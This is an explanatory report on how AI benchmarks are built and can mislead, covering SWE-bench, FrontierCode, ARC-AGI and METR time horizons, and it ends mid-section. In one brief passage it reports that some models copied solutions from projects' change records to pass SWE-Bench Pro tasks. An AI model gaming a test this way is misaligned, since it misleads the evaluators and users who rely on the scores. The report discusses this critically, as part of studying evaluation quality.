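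At least 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are at hand, for some of their questions. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. A convenience sample may not resemble the work that the score is supposed to predict.

These figures describe how carefully researchers designed and reported their benchmarks, not how wrong the scores are. A benchmark with no stated definition may still contain good questions. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with agreement on 46 papers that the team reviewed twice averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

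Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability being tested, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. To prepare for contamination, benchmark makers can keep some questions private and add a "canary string", a unique marker that lets AI developers filter the benchmark out of their training data. But even if no answers leak, developers who keep whichever methods raise a popular benchmark's score will gradually fit their models to the test.

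### Chance and selective reporting

The missing error estimates matter because companies often advertise small differences in score. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way, if the tasks are a random sample of the work being measured. Comparing two models task by task reduces the uncertainty, but few published tables allow it.

*Introducing SWE-2* (2026), an announcement from Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, reports that the company's new model, SWE-2, scored 50.0% on Cognition's own benchmark, against 50.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has 100 tasks, so the gap is about one task. The announcement also reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4, another coding benchmark, where SWE-2 got 27.3% and Fable 5.1 got 55.8%. A reader who saw only the first result would think the two models were equally good.

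Reporting bias can also raise a score when no single result is false. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of two points. If the company publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about three points above the versions' true level. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that selective reporting by companies had distorted Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of models.

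### The life of SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task gives a model the code of a well-known Python project and a user's description of a problem with it, both from before the problem was fixed. The model edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the edit, to show that it hasn't broken anything else. The edited code has to pass all the tests.

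OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, whose tests often rejected good solutions. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three of them judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the old benchmark had been understating what models could do.

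Most of the tasks are small. The programmers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could build a large system from scratch.

By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%. Scores rose because of changes in test setups as well as better models. On another subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its harness. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' results improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026. Companies have also used slightly different sets of tasks, leaving out those that would not run on their machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and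 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although Epoch AI expects such omissions to have little effect.

Progress had slowed by then to six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

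The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

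The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% was already close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates systems. The 362 tasks outside the audit may have faults of their own, such as tests that accept bad code, which an audit of failures would not find.

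OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it. To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 15 turns on each task to try to get other models to reproduce material they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks.

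Reciting a fix word for word is strong evidence that a model saw it in training, but it does not show how often memorisation turned a failure into a pass. OpenAI also gave no estimate of how many points contamination had added, so the contamination evidence alone does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements". Near saturation, however, a few memorised answers are enough to decide which model ranks first, and this was sufficient reason to stop using the benchmark for leading models.

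### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its support on 8 July 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, as The Stack reports in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

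OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken. In a separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, a narrower category that excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

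The best model's score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with this many faults. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. In the other faulty tasks, nearly 25% of the benchmark, a good solution could easily fail. The model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks, so it must have passed some of these unfair ones. It may have guessed what the original programmers wanted or had access to their solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later records and cutting off network access.

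### Wrong answers in expert-written exams

The coding benchmarks inherited their faults from projects that nobody had designed as exams, but questions that experts write specifically for AI can have wrong answers too. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's official chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. When the exam's organisers had experts check a sample of answers in these fields, the experts disagreed with about 18%.

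The way the organisers chose questions made such errors likely. They kept questions where leading models' answers didn't match the stored ones, but a correct answer also fails to match when the stored answer is mistaken. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps the other 190 and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. The same effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the tasks that o3 often failed.

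Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 18% of the key's answers in a subject are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had learned the errors.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even well-written tests check only what a program can check. A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people will be able to read and extend the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing which changes were written by humans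 and which by AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR measured models against that rate, counting acceptance on 34% of tasks as 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the models' results were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, and roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Maintainers rejected some of these changes for their style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

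The human baseline rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since they had one attempt and human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The maintainers normally require tests but ignored their absence here, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result is better evidence that there is a gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code than of how large that gap is today.

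Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to close the gap by turning maintainers' standards into the grading scheme. Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them accepting a change, and less serious points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, while other solutions earn a weighted total of the criteria they meet. One of the unusual checks requires the model to write its own tests, which must fail on the original code to show that they can detect the problem.

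One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user would see the same message, so ordinary tests would miss the flaw. The maintainer made it a blocker because only the first line would move if somebody later changed where warnings go. A score can therefore depend heavily on one maintainer's judgement, which is a concern because METR's maintainers rejected a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

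Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding a second copy of a bug when the user has mentioned only one. Cognition tested the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
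| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that a maintainer would accept is at least as high as a model's score, and probably higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality.

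Cognition has an interest in the results because it makes SWE-2, although it published a new version of the benchmark on which its own model dropped from third place to sixth. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" in its benchmark directory.

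### Why a flawed test can still rank models

A benchmark with serious faults may still rank models correctly. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and two models can solve 90% and 70% of the rest. They will score 72% and 56%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk, but the better model still ranks first.

This works only if the faults affect all models alike. If the weaker model has memorised the solutions to the impossible tasks, it gains 20 points and wins 76% to 72%. Contamination therefore harms a ranking more than wrong answers that no model has seen.

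Comparing many benchmarks reduces the risk, because one company's model is unlikely to have the same unfair advantage on all of them. Scores tend to rise together. Kearns, who also worked on the 445-benchmark review, describes two earlier studies of this pattern. Across 29 models, the average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across 591 models it was 0.73, and a single common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The two versions of FrontierCode also agree closely. If SWE-2 is left out, only the bottom two models swap places. But both versions come from one company and share a method, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent tests.

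### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Individual benchmarks saturate, so nobody can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 on a single test. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers.

Epoch AI assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the full method.

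A hypothetical example shows how the index compares models that never took the same test. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on that benchmark and 12% on a hard one. The latest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. If both curves have a steepness of 1 and the old model's capability is set at 0, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 0, because the formula gives 50% when C equals D. The newer model's capability is 2, because the formula gives 88% when C is 2 units above D. Its 12% on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4, and the latest model's 50% puts its capability at 4 too. The formula therefore predicts that the latest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

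The numbers on such a scale are arbitrary. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch AI's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. The scale could have given them 0 and 1 without changing any prediction, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Someone could stretch the top of the scale without changing the order of the models. This matters for METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which relied partly on a similar index. The order of the models supports a claim that they are improving, but a claim that progress is accelerating also depends on the spacing between them. The essay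 adds that people design new benchmarks in response to current models, so an apparent acceleration could come from a change in the tests.

### Separating size from ability

A common factor in the scores may not be an ability. If children aged 6 to 16 took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, their scores would rise together, mainly because older children do better at all three. A statistician who didn't know their ages might conclude that one general talent explained the results.

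Kearns argues that a language model's size, meaning its number of parameters, plays a similar role. Some researchers use factor analysis, a method from psychology, to look for hidden abilities behind the scores. They ignore size, so the main "ability" they find may largely reflect size. Others predict scores from "scaling laws", which relate performance to size or computing power. Their method treats every difference in scores as a difference in ability, even when an oddly worded question causes it.

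Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches. It first corrects each score for guessing and converts it to a scale on which the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. It then treats each ability as depending partly on the logarithm of the AI model's size, and each score as depending on the abilities plus an error specific to that test. Two AI models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and a low score caused by a badly worded test need not be counted as a lack of ability.

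Kearns fitted this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of task, such as following a chain of logic or detecting sarcasm. The combined model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. These results are good evidence that researchers should account for size before they name an ability.

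But the earlier studies suggest that model size is only part of the explanation. Size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor in the larger study, and about half of the variation in the broadest factor in the smaller one. The amount and quality of training data presumably explain some of the rest. Kearns's method also requires each model's size, which companies rarely reveal for their best models. Its data come from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025 because its tests had become obsolete.

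### What a ranking leaves out

FrontierCode scores can be used to rank models, but they don't measure the share of a programmer's work that a model can do, because they depend on which tasks Cognition picked and how strictly the maintainers graded them. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on one version and 17.7% on the other, but ranked near the bottom on both.

Converting an index value into a level of competence requires a reference point outside the index. Epoch AI provides curves that convert each value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but those scores are only as meaningful as the benchmarks. The human-written code changes METR uses are a better reference point because a result such as "half as often as accepted human work" has a practical meaning, at least for small fixes to three Python projects.

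The four-axis version of the index adds human test-takers to the same scale as the models. The single-axis version is poorly suited to this because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a benchmark's difficulty depends on who takes it. A model can therefore score above people on one test and below them on another, and no single point on the scale marks human level.

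## Tests that most people find easy

Some researchers build tests from tasks that ordinary people can do without training, which avoids the problem of deciding where human level falls on a combined index. A system with general ability should manage these too, so a clear failure is evidence that its ability is not general. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the best-known tests of this kind, defines AGI as the point when nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI.

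Passing one test that most people find easy shows much less about an AI system than failing it does. The task may have a shortcut that a narrow program can use, and developers can train a system for the task once they know what it looks like.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels hard. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. A machine can excel at mathematics and still fail at something a child can do, an uneven profile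 that researchers call jaggedness.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is separate from how skilled it already is. Suppose one player masters a new board game after five matches and another after five million. They may now play equally well, but the first is far better at learning. Testing how well they play would not reveal this difference, and a developer can always increase a system's skill with more practice data. Chollet therefore proposed comparing people and machines on tasks that neither has seen before.

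### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Solving the puzzles takes no language or outside facts, only basic ideas that psychologists think people share from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another.

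| Version | Task | Evidence that people can do it | Best AI score early on | Best by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer one rule from a few pairs of grids | Two people scored 97% and 98% | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several interacting rules | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% (launch) | 100% |

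ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first contest used a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in that year's contest reached 55.5%. Scores then rose quickly with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

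ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids of ARC-AGI-1 but required longer chains of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.1% at $2.74 a puzzle in mid-2026. On ARC-AGI-1, moving the same model from its lowest setting to its highest raised its score from 88.0% to 92.5% and more than tripled the cost, from $0.67 to $2.33 a puzzle.

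The ARC Prize Foundation came to suspect that models had practised on puzzles like its own. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the grids contained numbers and the prompt did not say which colour each number stood for. The model's written reasoning still used the right colours, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Models can practise even if no private puzzle leaks, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model then needs to learn much less during the test, which defeats the test's purpose.

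ARC-AGI-3 therefore replaced the puzzles with games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press one of a few keys or select a square. The player gets no explanation of the rules, the controls or how to win. In one game, a maze, the player has to discover what the guards and moving patrols do. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less.

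### What "easy for humans" means here

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. For many of the games, six or more of the ten people finished.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game. As many as eight of the ten testers could have failed at some games, so the claim does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. The two people who took ARC-AGI-1 each solved nearly everything, but two is a very small sample. The later versions have much better human data, but that data gives weaker grounds for saying that most people would find every task easy.

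The efficiency baseline is also demanding. For each level, the designers set it at the median number of actions among people who completed the level. This median excludes people who gave up, and about half of those who succeeded used more actions than the baseline, so an average member of the public would score well below 100%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

An AI's score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI used, then squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring increases the penalty for trial and error. Later levels also carry more weight, because luck may be enough to pass the first. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15.

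Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. An AI that beats the baseline on a level earns a little extra credit, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. The paper's text limits a level's score to 115% while its formula allows 132%, but no game can score above 100%.

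Under this rule, an AI that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the baseline speed, would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Leading models were failing even levels that the designers had deliberately made easy.

The rule counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing a point. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much time or money it uses.

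### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In early July 2026 the best verified score on the private games was still only 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's general-purpose features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

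The table combines these results with later ones from ARC Prize's list of results and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's newest model leads in the last column, but Anthropic's leads on the Standard harness. The differences in the last column are too small to show much about which model is best, because the benchmark is saturated under those conditions. The Standard harness still separates the models, though partly by their skill at writing notes to themselves. Memory features do not explain the whole rise since early July, because GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

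The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved, so the model cost around 20 times as much. On the Standard harness, the model cost less and scored higher at its highest reasoning setting ($26,098 and 62.7%) than at its medium setting ($48,090 and 38.6%), perhaps because a model wastes fewer moves when it has correctly inferred how a game works.

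Smaller systems have also improved, with a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing, without internet access. While playing, its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files they could consult later. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together, so it partly measures the designers' skill.

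ARC Prize discounts scores from harnesses that people have designed around its games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 99% by having models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what they had seen and use it to plan. They used the easier public set, and they used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. GPT-6 Astra's score is much stronger evidence because it came from private games and the model had only general-purpose memory features.

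### What a perfect score leaves open

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By Chollet's measure, the model learned these games more efficiently than most of the people who solved them. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win.

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of invented games in the same style. Outsiders cannot inspect the leading models' training data, so they don't know how unfamiliar the format was. The strongest evidence against this concern would be a similar result on a new kind of task soon after the task's release.

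ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but, as it warned at launch, not proof of AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus reaches a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance and that it builds explicit models of the games, but he asks how robust that ability is and expects problems with open-ended tasks. Some early evidence from office work supports him. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026) tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

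ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which many people would not find easy. If the new tasks are hard for most people, failing them will no longer show that a system lacks ordinary competence.

### Everyday sense and housework

ARC-AGI doesn't test most of the abilities Moravec had in mind. Its games avoid language and everyday knowledge, and nothing happens in them until the player acts, so quick reactions and physical skill don't matter.

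SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions released in 2024, covers some of the missing everyday knowledge. One question gives a series of numbers for ice cubes dropped into a pan where an egg is frying, then asks how many whole cubes are in the pan a few minutes later. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, so the numbers are irrelevant. Nine people averaged about 84%, while the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 42%.

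In 2025, Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks for a simulated robot. The winning entry scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. People had already completed the same tasks by steering the simulated robot, so the obstacle was the software controlling the robot rather than its body. The simulation also left out some of the difficulties of a real kitchen.

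Both results predate every model in the table of late-2026 scores. They are good evidence about the systems of their time, but the gaps they show may have closed since, as the gap on ARC-AGI-3 did within months.

### What a viral failure proves

Many people learn about chatbots' failures on easy questions from screenshots of absurd mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers one easy question in 100,000 incorrectly, and people ask it ten million of them in a day. They will see about 100 failures, and somebody will post the funniest. Somebody would also post a failure from a chatbot that was wrong 1,000 times as often. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the screenshot about which of the two chatbots produced it, just as they can learn little from one announced success without knowing how many attempts came before it.

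Some failures have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. In 2024, people mocked language models for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". These models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so their input doesn't show the spelling directly. A model can avoid the problem by first writing the word out letter by letter. A question's wording can also mislead a model. If someone changes one detail of a famous riddle, a model that gives the traditional answer may have missed the change or taken it for a typo.

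GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on a test that most people find easy, partly because of the test setup. OpenAI credits the model with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can win. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous and contrasted it with the model's achievements. Three weeks after the model's release, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest moves from the record.

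After OpenAI changed both settings, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its score across the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The critics had underestimated the model, but they were right that it had a serious weakness, since even with its memory restored it scored more than 60 points below the human baseline.

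Defenders of easy tests argue that some failures are informative even when they are rare. Accountants sometimes make ordinary slips in addition, but if one insisted that an ice cube would survive in a hot frying pan, a client would have reason to wonder how that accountant arrived at other answers. Similarly, a mistake that no competent person would make suggests that a system gets its right answers by an unfamiliar method, which may fail elsewhere in ways that are hard to predict.

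The argument is sound if the failure is stable. A critic can test this by asking the model the question 20 times in fresh conversations, rewording it, and checking that the model received all the information a person would have. If the model still fails nearly every time, it has a real gap, and one such gap refutes the claim that it can do whatever an ordinary person can, though it doesn't invalidate the model's other results. If the model fails once in 1,000 tries, it has the ability, and the open question is how reliable it is. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about the same model's failures, and both can easily be true.

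## Difficulty measured in human working time

In software work, the time a task takes a skilled person predicts fairly well whether an AI system will succeed at it, even though Moravec's paradox suggests that human effort is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on this relationship. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A time horizon is easier to interpret than a score of 150 on a capability index because most people can picture an hour of a programmer's work.

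### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they complete a task from written instructions, and a program scores what they produce. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the 228 tasks that METR used until this autumn. About four people typically attempted each task. METR took the geometric mean of only the successful times, so one hour and four hours would average to two hours instead of two and a half. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR used an expert's estimate.

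Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually eight times each, and the program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits each model's results with an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

P is the model's chance of success, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten to twenty. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar ones, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that one kind of puzzle does not dominate.

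Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of t at which β(log2 h − log2 t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.6 gives 2.3, and halving 10 hours 2.3 times leaves about two hours. The gap can be wider for real models. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, according to a METR research note by Alexander Barry (2026).

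### What a ten-hour horizon promises

A ten-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people ten hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes much sooner. The figure does not mean that the model can work dependably for ten hours without supervision. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, lists that reading among several common mistakes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). The model can be unreliable on a series of shorter tasks too. With an 88% chance of success on each one-hour task, it would complete ten independent tasks without a failure only about 28% of the time.

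The tasks are also simpler than most jobs of the same length. They are self-contained, require no knowledge of a particular company's code, and have instructions that don't change halfway through. A model could have a ten-hour horizon on these tasks and still struggle with a ten-hour job that depends on knowing what a colleague meant in last week's meeting.

A model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, as with the simulated business tasks and the Erdős conjectures, so the 50% figure is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each attempt at any one task. If every attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that the real share was 83%. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the curve would suggest.

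Kwa notes that some work is not worth automating until the success rate reaches 98% or more, especially where errors are damaging and hard to spot. Extending the example curve gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but that number is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

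Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. The model may need human help half as often, but the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To measure how much time a model saves, researchers have to record how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output, as METR does in separate trials.

### From one hour to 27

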